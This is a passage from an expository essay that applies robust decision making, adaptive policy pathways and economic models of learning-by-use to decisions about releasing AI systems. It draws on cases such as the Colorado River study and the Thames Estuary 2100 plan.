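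3. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures, then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does limited damage.
4. The analyst chooses a box from the resulting series, sets aside the cases inside it, and can run the algorithm again to look for a second cluster of failures.

One box might contain the cases in which repairs take more than 50 days and attackers need fewer than ten. If it holds 250 cases, including 150 of the 200 failures, its density (the share of its cases that are failures) is 60%, and its coverage (the share of all failures that it contains) is 75%. Narrowing the box might leave 120 cases, 96 of them failures, which raises the density to 80% but lowers the coverage to 48%. The analyst also wants a box that people can describe in a few words, and simplifying it usually lowers both density and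 coverage.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes how David Groves and Lempert applied scenario discovery to water supply in southern California. They had 24 strategies and a model of urban demand with 16 uncertain inputs, which they sampled at 500 points. They tested the strategy that looked best on the state's own forecast, and counted it as failing wherever another strategy was cheaper by more than a set amount. Two boxes, defined by ranges of three inputs, best summarized the failures. The inputs were population growth, the cost of efficiency measures, and how much water people would save without being asked. The strategy built too much supply in the "Soft Landing" box and too little in the "Rapid Growth" box. The boxes covered 75% of the failures, and failures made up 63% of the points in one box and 61% in the other.

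Helgeson mainly argues that methods like this help people draw up the table of options and states, a step decision theory usually leaves out. Theorists tend to start from a finished table, but much of the difficulty in a real decision lies in drawing it up. Scenario discovery reduces 16 inputs to three states, and experts who could never agree on probabilities for all the inputs may still have a useful opinion about whether growth will be rapid.

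The simplification leaves out a lot. The strategy did well enough in 39% of the Rapid Growth cases, and a quarter of all its failures lay outside both boxes. Even these percentages are estimates, because the study had only 500 runs, and trying just a high and a low value for each of 16 inputs would take 65,536. The boxes also describe the weaknesses of one strategy, so a table built from them may be a poor guide to the others. Helgeson answers that analysts can repeat the exercise centred on a different strategy, although theorists generally expect the analysis of a decision to produce one definitive table.

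Once the analysts know where a policy fails, they can change it. For example, if a release policy fails when repairs are slow and attackers are fast, the developer could give software maintainers the system three months before anyone else. The analysts then test the new policy on the same cases, along with any that might cause problems for it in particular.

Changes of this kind usually involve a tradeoff, and an RDM study should show it. For the US Bureau of Reclamation's 2012 study of the Colorado River, analysts simulated four packages of water projects in 23,508 futures. In futures where supply declined, two packages did best at keeping Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, from falling critically low, and they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental projects protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year. The choice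 between them depends on how much water users value a reliable supply, which simulations can't determine.

### Whether good enough is good enough

Lempert and colleagues have written that RDM does not determine the best strategy and only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. But they also describe robustness and satisficing as especially suitable standards under deep uncertainty, and Mogensen and Thorstad interpret this description literally.

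Robustness is attractive because a policy that is best under somebody's favored estimate may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the standard rules for imprecise probabilities are open to a similar complaint. Under the maximality rule, one outlying probability is enough to make an option permissible, however badly the option does under all the others. Rules that use only the lowest expected value, or only the lowest and highest, ignore the rest, just as Hurwicz's rule ignores the middle payoffs.

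None of this shows that a policy need only be good enough, because a robust method can still optimise. For example, the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, picks the option that is best on the largest number of probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing it to approval voting, with states of the world as the voters. In approval voting, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

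Approval voting keeps similar candidates from splitting the vote. In the developer's table, full release is the best option in three states and defenders only is best in two, so full release wins if each state counts as one vote for its best option. If the developer adds two slightly altered versions of full release, one a point better at 30 days and the other a point better at 45, each of the three versions is best in one state, and the defenders-only option wins with two. If each state instead counts as an approval of every option worth at least +10, screened access has four approvals before and after the change.

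This protection depends on a fixed standard. If "good enough" means having a small regret, the verdict on a policy depends on which other policies are available, as it does under minimax regret, and adding an option can turn approvals into rejections. RDM analysts often use regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad argue against defining satisficing by it.

The most obvious problem with a fixed standard is that somebody has to choose it, and the result depends on the choice. In the table, screened access wins if good enough means +10, ties with full release at +15 and loses to it at +25. The count also doesn't reflect how badly an option fails. If the −20 for screened access were −3,000, the option would still be good enough in four of the five states. A developer who faces possible catastrophes would therefore need a second requirement, such as a limit on the loss in any credible state, and would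 again have to argue about which states are credible.

We do not yet know from experience whether people who satisfice make better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the tools are recent and the policies have effects over decades, so existing evaluations mostly measure how people use the tools and what they think of them. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing must rest largely on intuition. Developers who make many release decisions and can see some of the effects within months could in principle gather better evidence than climate planners can.

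### Whether counting cases brings probabilities back

RDM is meant for situations where nobody can defend a set of probabilities. Yet anyone who prefers a policy because it succeeds in 80% of cases seems to be treating the cases as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this worry back to early work on robustness. Starr's criterion gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers on robustness, acknowledged that their measure gives the same answer as Laplace's rule if an acceptable outcome counts as 1 and any other as 0.

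The measure is therefore sensitive, as that rule is, to how the analyst divides the states. Suppose the developer adds repair times of 80, 85 and 90 days, in which screened access does harm and defenders only is still worth +20. Screened access is now good enough in four of the eight states and defenders only in six, so the choice switches to defenders only without any new evidence. Sampling evenly does not solve this, because the result still depends on whether the analyst measures repair in days or as a speed. The result also depends on the range sampled. Helgeson observes that experts may set wider limits for an input when they are more uncertain about it, which tends to make that input look more important in explaining failure.

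Mogensen and Thorstad think the charge may be answerable. One partial answer is that some comparisons can be made without counting. Screened access is good enough in every state where full release is, and also at 60 days, so it is the more robust of the two however the states are weighted. But screened access and the defenders-only policy succeed in different states, so comparing them requires weights. Another answer is to use the runs only to find where each policy fails and let people apply their own probabilities, as Robalino and Lempert did with their map. This avoids the charge but no longer identifies the most robust policy. An analyst who reports a percentage should state how the cases were chosen and check whether another reasonable choice would reverse the ranking.

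### Exploratory models of AI policy

People who write about AI governance recommend these methods more often than they use them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most underused tools in the field, and says it can reveal unintended consequences even when it cannot predict outcomes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments draw up a broad set of AI scenarios, list the capabilities each would require, and use robust decision making to help decide which capabilities to fund. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers five scenarios for testing policies, built by combining uncertainties such as how fast AI improves and who has access to it. Five scenarios are easier to discuss than 5,000 simulation runs, but they can miss the combination of conditions that would make a policy fail.

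*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) uses RDM to analyze how governments should influence automation. It distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from vertical automation, which improves tasks that machines already do. Sytsma simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of scenarios, varying the rate of automation, the gains in productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. He judged the packages by growth in income and inequality, by regret, and by how often they reached a given goal.

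For every goal, the best packages all included strong incentives for vertical automation. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads on its own. The higher the economic growth target, the fewer combinations of policy and technology could reach it.

The finding about vertical automation is robust across the scenarios, but they all come from one economic model. Sytsma also calls for better ways to tell the two kinds of automation apart in real firms, which a government would need before it could subsidise one and restrain the other. The study defines robustness as the *probability* of reaching the desired outcome across scenarios, which shows how easily a share of simulated cases can be presented as a likelihood.

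RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* also relies on simulation, using a growth model to compare a world of autonomous AI agents with one of narrow tools that make people more productive, from 2025 to 2045. Both studies cover the whole economy. No published study seems to test release policies for a particular AI system across thousands of simulated cases that include attackers, defenders and rivals.

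Practical obstacles may explain part of the gap. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, surveyed specialists and catalogued 16 software tools and 28 guides and other resources. Most of the tools work in any field, but the software still has difficulty with large problems. The guidance focuses more on water than on other fields, and few guides give technical instructions for a specific method.

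The quality of the models is a harder obstacle. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a classification by Warren Walker and colleagues that separates uncertainty about a model's inputs and parameters from uncertainty about its structure and about what it should include. The Bureau of Reclamation's model of the Colorado River tracks water month by month through the river and 12 reservoirs. The future climate is deeply uncertain, but water that enters a reservoir has to stay there, flow out or evaporate, and planners can check the model against long records. Most of their uncertainty is about the model's inputs, which RDM handles well.

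With AI, people disagree about the model's structure. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares economic forecasts that range from modest productivity gains to explosive growth and wholesale restructuring. Adjusting a single parameter would not reconcile these forecasts, because they are built on such different ideas of what AI does. Unlike rivers, attackers change their methods in response to policy, and a model of release would have to represent this. Robalino and Lempert could discard any combination of inputs that failed to reproduce 50 years of history, but a developer has at most a few years of data, mostly about weaker systems.

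A developer could still write several models based on rival theories, for instance one in which attackers gain most from a new system and another in which defenders do, and test every policy in all of them. If a policy fails under both theories whenever repairs take more than 50 days, the developer has learned that repair times are worth measuring before release. If it fails under only one, the developer has learned which theory the decision depends on. Either result would be useful even if both models predicted poorly. The percentage of runs in which a policy succeeded would be much less informative, because it would depend on how many models of each kind the developer happened to write.

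## Adaptive pathways: acting now and agreeing in advance when to change

Suppose a developer finds that a release policy fails when organisations are slow to install repairs, but doesn't know how slow they will be. It can still act by following an adaptive pathway. It decides in advance which repair times would lead it to expand or withdraw access, starts with a limited step it can reverse, and measures repair times while people use the system.

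### What a reversible first step is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices in which one option permanently destroys something, such as building over a wild valley. If the planner will know more later, a calculation that uses only today's averages makes the irreversible option look better than it is, because only a planner who has waited can use the new knowledge. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value, and it matters even to people who don't mind risk.

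Suppose the developer's choice covers two six-month periods. Publishing the system's weights now is worth +60 or −40, as before, and nobody can undo it. The developer could instead run a trial in the first period, offering hosted access to a limited group. The trial itself is worth +5 if the system is beneficial and −5 if it is harmful, and by the end the developer knows which it is. The developer then withdraws the system if it is harmful or releases it in full if it is beneficial. Full release at that point is worth +45 rather than +60, because most people have gone without the system for six months.

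| Option | Beneficial | Harmful | Largest regret | Expected value at p = 0.2 | Expected value at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | +60 | −40 | 40 | −20 | +30 |
| Trial, then decide | +50 | −5 | 10 | +6 | +33.5 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The trial has the highest expected value whenever p is between about 0.09 and 0.78. The advisers who put p at 0.2 and those who put it at 0.7 can therefore agree on the trial without settling their disagreement about p. The trial is also the best choice under minimax regret. Under maximin the developer still withholds, because the trial could lose 5.

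Most of the trial's advantage comes from being able to stop. Suppose a developer ran the trial and then released in full whatever the results, and releasing a harmful system late added 35 to the harm. The payoffs would be +50 or −40, which average +0.5 at p = 0.45, compared with +19.75 for a developer who acts on the results.

In this example, the delay reduces the value from +60 to +50, a loss of 10. For the advisers at 0.7, immediate release becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 15. Delaying a medical system that would save many lives in those six months could easily cause a loss larger than that.

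In the valley example, people learn more whether or not anybody builds, but much of the evidence about an AI system comes only from using it. A developer who withholds the system therefore keeps the choice open but may learn little. Withholding can also be hard to reverse if a rival's system becomes the standard in the meantime.

### How planners draw up a pathway

In Dynamic Adaptive Planning, which Warren Walker and colleagues set out in 2001, planners start with a single basic plan and protect it. They write down the assumptions it depends on. For each assumption that might fail, they choose a signpost (a quantity to monitor) and a trigger (the value at which an agreed change takes effect). They also prepare contingency actions. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, as when a developer tightens identity checks on users. A corrective action changes the plan, for instance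 by lowering a limit on queries. A capitalising action takes advantage of an opportunity, such as by extending access after good results. If the assumptions collapse, the planners start again.

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP) combines these ideas with a map of alternative sequences. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

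1. Planners describe the system, the main uncertainties and what would count as success.
2. They find the conditions under which the current policy would stop meeting its goal, its "adaptation tipping point". Scenarios turn this into a use-by date, which comes sooner if conditions change fast.
3. They list other possible actions and find the tipping point of each.
4. They link actions into pathways, in which each action takes over when the one before can no longer succeed.
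5. They compare the pathways, keep a few, and add contingency actions, signposts and triggers.
6. They carry out the first action and monitor.

The map looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and interchanges mark where planners can switch to another action. In an illustrative map by Kwakkel and colleagues, the current policy fails after four years. Two of the four possible replacements would last a century in every climate scenario, and a third would last that long in all but the severe ones. The fourth would last only about five more years, but planners could then switch to any of the other three.

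Planners have to set the trigger well before the tipping point. Curran, Wreford and Logan (2023), in *Decision-making in our uncertain world*, give the example of a coastal community that can tolerate no more than 0.8 metres of sea-level rise. Building defences takes time, so the community starts discussing them at 0.2 metres and must decide on them by 0.5. The remaining 0.3 metres allow 30 years for construction if the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, but only 15 if it rises by 20. Curran and colleagues say the cautious approach is to use the worst-case scenario when converting metres into years.

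### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of gates across the river in east London that closes when a very high tide threatens to flood the city. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and other structures, it protects 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review by the public body that manages flood risk in England. The agency and its partners published their plan for the estuary in 2012 without choosing what would eventually replace or strengthen the barrier. They fixed thresholds instead, which *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists:

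| What the agency monitors | Threshold | Work to complete before then |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier closures a year, on average | 50 | Raise the defences upstream by 0.5 m and let higher tides through |
| Water level at Southend-on-Sea that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year | 5.24 m | Raise the defences downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| The same measure at the barrier | 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 m |

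The limit of 50 closures exists because engineers need time to maintain the gates. With higher walls upstream, operators can leave the barrier open on more tides.

The Environment Agency expects the present Thames Barrier to stop giving enough protection in 2070. Because design and construction take many years, the agency plans to choose what to do by 2040. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, last updated in December 2025, sets out seven options, including upgrading the present barrier and building a new one downstream. At the 3.6 millimetres a year that the estuary averaged between 1990 and 2018, the sea would rise about 11 centimetres between 2040 and 2070, and more if the rise keeps accelerating.

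Waiting until 2040 makes sense partly because four of the options now have very similar balances of cost and benefit, and better data may show clearer differences between them. The other three options have locks and a second set of gates. The agency cannot justify their cost on current projections, although it expects to need a barrier with these features by 2120 whichever option it picks.

The agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. When projections change, it reschedules the works but keeps the planned heights of the defences. It has already brought the first raising of the upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050. Some indicators are harder to use. For example, the 2021 review found that river flows were increasing, but it was difficult to tell a lasting change from natural variation.

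To keep the options open, the agency also needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses one, and demand for land in the estuary is very high.

### Whether the signal comes in time

A pathway works only if the signal arrives before the harm, somebody is bound to act on it, and they can still undo the earlier step. The sea rises slowly enough for reviews every five years. With an AI system, the timing needs checking:

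signal lag + response time < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Suppose incident reports take six weeks to show that criminals are using a system, and the developer needs another four weeks to confirm the finding, decide and withdraw access. If the harm becomes irreversible after eight weeks, the withdrawal comes two weeks too late. Cutting the reporting lag to three weeks would bring the total down to seven, as would authorising the withdrawal in advance if that cut the response to one week. Either change leaves a margin of only one week, which could be lost if a committee reviews the figures only once a month.

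If the trial fails this test, because even limited access sets off the whole harm and the developer withdraws too late, it is worth +50 or −40. Immediate full release is worth +60 or −40, so it is never worse and sometimes better. A developer in this position has to respond faster, find a first step that does harm more slowly, or treat the choice as irreversible.

The second condition depends on institutions. Curran and colleagues list as a weakness of DAPP that nothing currently ensures future decision-makers will follow the plan. A developer whose customers pay for a system has a strong incentive to dismiss an alarming figure as unreliable. It would help if access ended on a set date unless someone renewed it, because the system would then be withdrawn if no one acted.

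Writing triggers into law makes them harder to explain away but also harder to update. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, discuss SB 1047, a Californian bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Legislators passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, its threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, and changing the threshold would have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and revise such definitions, although this would mean somewhat less democratic control.

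A deployment can also become harder to reverse over time. A developer can switch off hosted access on the first day with little disruption, but a year later hospitals may rely on the system to find flaws in their software, and withdrawing it would leave them more vulnerable. Decision-makers therefore need to recalculate the net benefit of stopping at each stage.

### Triggers when nobody knows the sign

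Everybody on the Thames agrees that a higher sea is worse. Curran and colleagues say that DAPP works best when the uncertain condition moves in only one direction. Under sign uncertainty, a change in the indicator may be good or bad news, so a trigger that only detects change is not enough.

Suppose 200 break-ins a month occur before the flaw-finding model is released, and organisations notice and report half of them, or 100. If the model is beneficial, break-ins fall to 160, but organisations also use it to spot intruders, so they report 80% of break-ins, or 128. If the model is harmful, break-ins rise to 260 and organisations still report half, or 130. A trigger set at a 20% rise in reports would lead the developer to withdraw the model in both cases. The trial would then be worth only +5 or −5, an average of −0.5 at p = 0.45. Auditors could tell the cases apart by checking a random sample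 of all organisations, not only those that had reported break-ins.

The same point holds for alarms that are only partly reliable. Hearing an alarm that sounds 90% of the time whether the system is beneficial or harmful does not change a 0.45 probability of benefit. If the alarm sounds 90% of the time for harmful systems and 30% of the time for beneficial ones, hearing it lowers that probability to about 0.21.

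Benefit and harm may also arrive at different times. Attackers can use a new flaw within days, while organisations may take 60 days to install the repair, so even a beneficial release could begin with a rise in break-ins. A developer who judged such a release after six weeks would stop it, but waiting ten weeks for clearer evidence would miss the eight-week limit if the system were harmful. No choice of trigger level removes this conflict. Giving software maintainers access first may ease it, since more repairs would be in place before attackers could use the model.

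An adaptive plan needs one trigger for expanding access, another for withdrawing it, and a rule for results that fall between them. Holding access steady while more data come in delays the benefits of wider access if the system is beneficial, and lets the damage continue if it is harmful.

### How pathways compare with robust decision making

Kwakkel and colleagues applied DAPP and RDM to the same flood management problem on the Waas, a hypothetical stretch of river modelled on part of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The climate, land use, strength of the dikes and damage from floods were uncertain, and planners could choose among 20 measures, from higher dikes to floating houses.

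With RDM, they first simulated 5,000 futures without any new policy. Flood damage over the century exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them, and 91% of those combined severe climate change with urban growth. After several rounds of testing and redesign, they arrived at a plan that raises the dikes to one standard now and to a stricter one if the river shows signs of severe climate change. The signpost is the number of days with very low flow, averaged over 30 years, which is a long lag even for a river.

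For DAPP, a search algorithm tried 1,000 pathways and kept 11, each with a different balance of cost, damage and deaths. As a first step, raising the dikes would be enough for 50 to 75 years, while small or medium-sized schemes to give the river more room would be enough for only a few years.

Neither method was better overall. None of the 11 DAPP pathways beat the RDM plan on every measure. RDM needed 70,000 runs of the model to DAPP's 200,000, and it showed much more clearly which conditions cause failure, which helps planners choose signposts. But it examined only 14 policies, and which ones it reached depended on the analysts' earlier choices. DAPP covered far more sequences and showed which options each first step leaves open. Kwakkel and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, for instance with RDM supplying the signposts for a set of pathways.

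The two sets of plans also differed in when they changed course. The low-flow signpost is meant to give warning before a disaster, whereas the pathways moved to the next measure only if a flood of a given size had occurred within the past five years. DAPP does not have to work that way, since the researchers set this rule for the algorithm. The difference could be decisive for an AI release, because a rule triggered by the first disaster is useless if that disaster is the irreversible harm.

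The comparison covers one invented case and judges the plans themselves, not their results. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* points out that both methods also assume the parties largely agree on which outcomes matter and where the system's boundaries lie. People who disagree over whether faster medical research is worth an increase in fraud would also disagree over when a release has stopped meeting its goal, and therefore over where to set the trigger.

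### Proposals to keep options open on advanced AI

In April 2026 two publications proposed that governments preserve their options on AI as a matter of national strategy. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. They assume there is a real chance that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, but that how it would do so is very uncertain. They also think some oversight will be inevitable and that the capacity for it takes years to build. Lead time is also why the Environment Agency has to choose a barrier 30 years early.

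Their measures include reporting requirements for developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and hiring more experts. They want governments to spend almost without limit on these, since even a small chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. They also favour if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, but they don't propose a specific condition. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, commented that deciding when to exercise the option is the harder problem.

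*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), addresses an all-out race between states towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Drawing on the Cold War, they recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. These measures are meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to maximise American decision-makers' long-term options, though they may leave other governments with fewer options.

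Winter and Bullock say their measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. The greater drawback may be that developers go on releasing systems while a government builds capacity. Every set of published weights and every industry that comes to depend on AI leaves the government with fewer options later. Someone who fears irreversible harm could therefore argue that a temporary restriction keeps more options open. Winter and Bullock reply that regulation is itself hard to reverse, and they rely on a rough rule that new technologies have usually been beneficial in the long run. Relying on that rule means taking a view about p that the advisers who put p at 0.2 have no reason to share.

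The approach suits AI companies better than strict rules would. Bullock discusses this concern in an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast and argues that people who want strict rules should still prefer the approach to the status quo. He is right if they can keep pressing for stricter rules in the meantime, but his argument is weaker if legislators treat capacity-building as a reason to delay those rules.

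Libertarians worry, conversely, that a government equipped to regulate will find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures only gather information or build expertise, and that elected officials can oversee the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents. Yet they acknowledge that the classic catastrophes, such as losing control of an AI system, call for fast executive action. A government without these powers is less able to abuse its position, but it may respond too slowly, for example by taking four weeks when it has only two.

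## Economic models of learning before and during release

The value of a limited first step depends on where the evidence comes from, and economists who have modelled such steps give different advice largely because they make different assumptions about that evidence. Evidence may build up over time or only with use, and the developer may see it before the regulator does. All of these models start from a prior, the probability somebody gives to a state before the evidence arrives, so people who cannot agree on a prior need to know which conclusions depend on it.

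### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" occurs at an unknown date and causes damage in every sector that has switched. Some of those sectors can then switch back, but the others cannot. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

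A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > m × λ × η × [O/(r − gₒ) + (d − 1) × N/(r − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. A disaster is coming with probability m. If it is, it strikes at a yearly rate λ, and the sector is then stuck with probability η. The damage is d times the new technology's output, and society discounts the future at rate r. The bracket is a stuck sector's total loss: the output it could have had from the old technology plus the net damage from the new one.

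Sectors differ in d, and those where a disaster would do the least damage switch first. The others follow as m falls, so adoption is gradual. It is cautious because a switch may be permanent, which gives waiting an option value.

Faster growth of the new technology widens the yearly gain, N − O, over time, but it also increases the damage, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that misuse of a more capable technology does more harm. Take a sector where d is 3, with a discount rate of 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the net damage to a stuck sector has a present value of 2/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 143 times its current yearly output. If it grows by 3.8%, the figure is 2/(0.04 − 0.038), or 1,000 times. The only loss from waiting is the output forgone in the meantime, because the technology keeps improving whether or not anybody uses it.

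In their numerical illustration, the old technology grows by 2% a year, d runs from 1 to 5, and half of the sectors that have switched get stuck. A disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The starting value of m is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Applying the condition year by year gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors using the technology if it grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using it if it grows 3.8% a year |
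|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With faster growth, adoption starts earlier but then proceeds much more slowly. Part of the delay in both columns occurs because the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one.

The result about growth depends on the assumption that damage rises with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman show in an appendix that if damage is instead a fixed amount, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The assumption probably holds for damage from cyberattacks, but it may not hold for the harm done when pupils no longer write their own essays.

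A more basic problem is that the model assumes society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. With slower growth, nobody uses it for about the first 18 years, yet m falls from 20% to 9% in that time. If a developer kept a flaw-finding model locked away for 18 years, the absence of a disaster would be almost no evidence about what would happen after release. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption might in practice increase the risk or speed up learning.

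They also find that when private firms make the decision and bear only part of the damage, they switch too early, and sectors sometimes switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all sectors can delay adoption but cannot correct the order. Their alternative, a "regulatory sandbox", lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the others until a set date. If firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone.

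### Learning by use

Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) changes the assumption about learning and reaches nearly the opposite advice. In its model, a planner chooses how widely people use an AI system in each of two periods. If the system is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period equals the share of people using the system. The planner therefore learns nothing if nobody uses it and learns the truth if everyone does.

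In the running example, suppose full release is worth +60 per period if the system is beneficial and −40 if it is harmful, and ignore discounting. As before, a planner who expects to learn nothing releases if the probability of benefit, p, is above 0.4. If the planner can learn from use and undo the release, a harmful system loses 40 once and a beneficial one yields 60 twice, so the expected value of full release is 120p − 40(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.25. A planner with p at 0.3 should therefore accept an expected loss of 10 in the first period to learn whether the system is beneficial.

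The advice changes again if nobody can undo the release. The first-period users then stay exposed even after the planner learns that the system is harmful, which makes a partial release attractive:

| Probability of benefit | First-period release with no learning | Learning from use, release reversible | Learning from use, release irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
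| 0.38 | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When release is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a mildly pessimistic one more willing to release. At 0.5 the planner holds back a quarter of the population in case a warning comes, and at 0.38 the planner releases to nearly half of it to find out whether a warning will come. If evidence came from a laboratory rather than from release, pessimists would have no reason to release early.

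The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests can find a system's direct effects but not the effects of people adapting to it. For example, generative AI may discourage pupils by making school assessment harder, but over a longer period it also gives them new, personalised ways to learn. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once everybody uses it. The same applies to the flaw-finding model.

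The case for early release weakens if harm is hard to recognise. Gans assumes that full release always reveals a harmful system by the end of the first period. If it did so only 30% of the time, the planner in the reversible case would need p above about 0.36 instead of 0.25, and would lose most of the benefit of learning. The model also excludes harm that grows out of control before the first period ends.

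Preparing for harm can also substitute for learning about it. If better cyber defences make a harmful release less damaging, the planner loses less by using the system without knowing whether it is harmful, and so gains less from finding out early.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

In both of these models, a single planner weighs the evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead assumes that a developer decides, is more optimistic than the regulator, and keeps its exact beliefs private. The usual economic remedy for harm to third parties is a corrective tax, which charges the developer for the damage.

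Suppose users gain 60 from a system, the developer collects all of it in fees, and the system does 100 in damage to other people if it is harmful. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 80%, so it expects damage of 80 and judges that release isn't worthwhile. The developer must pay a tax equal to any damage that occurs, but it puts the probability of harm at 30%. It expects to pay 30 and keep 30, so it releases the system. If the two had agreed on the probability, the same tax would have led the developer to make the choice the regulator wanted.

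The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the damage. A large enough charge stops any release, so taxes can settle the final decision, but they are worse at setting the size of a trial. Suppose that a trial on a share s of the population reveals whether the system is beneficial with probability √s, that developer and regulator can end it afterwards, and that the second period counts as much as the first. With p = 0.2, the trial itself produces an expected net loss of 20s. If it reveals the answer, the expected gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, because a beneficial system then goes to everybody. The trial's expected value, 12√s − 20s, is highest when s is 9%.

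A developer that has to pay for all damage would choose a trial on 25% of the population if its p is 0.25, and on 81% if its p is 0.3. An additional charge per user that cut the second developer's trial to 9% would cut the first's to below 5%. The regulator doesn't know which developer it is dealing with, and if the charge depended on developers' stated beliefs, they would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are.

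Limiting the size of the trial solves this problem. If the regulator caps it at 9%, both developers run a trial of that size, because both would prefer a larger one. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-stage policy of this sort reaches the social optimum in their model. In the first stage, the regulator either allows immediate release or limits the system to a trial. In the second, it uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. A tax could do the same only if it worked like a cap, taking all the developer's revenue once the trial exceeded the permitted size.

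A trial followed by approval also works where a developer could not pay for the damage, because it doesn't rely on collecting the money afterwards. If a harmful release did 3,000 in damage and the developer could lose at most its revenue of 60, a tax on actual damage would deter too little even if everyone agreed about the risk.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the trials their theory describes. In their theory, developers run some trials voluntarily but make them too large because they ignore most of the damage to others.

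Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare with the regulator's beliefs, so their "social optimum" is optimal only according to those beliefs. If the regulator believes 0.2 when the evidence supports 0.7, the policy will still be based on 0.2. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator. A more pessimistic developer might run too small a trial, and a cap would not enlarge it. Finally, the two-stage policy requires a release that the developer can undo. Otherwise, the regulator can only allow systems with a positive expected value and forbid the rest.

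### When the regulator does not know what the developer will learn

A developer usually sees test results and incident reports first, and the regulator may not know how informative they are. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator that has no probabilities for what the developer might learn as it scales up a technology. The regulator looks for the policy with the best guarantee, meaning the highest expected payoff under the least favourable way the developer could learn. The model assumes that scaling up is irreversible and that the developer accepts more risk than the regulator would, for instance because it bears only part of the harm.

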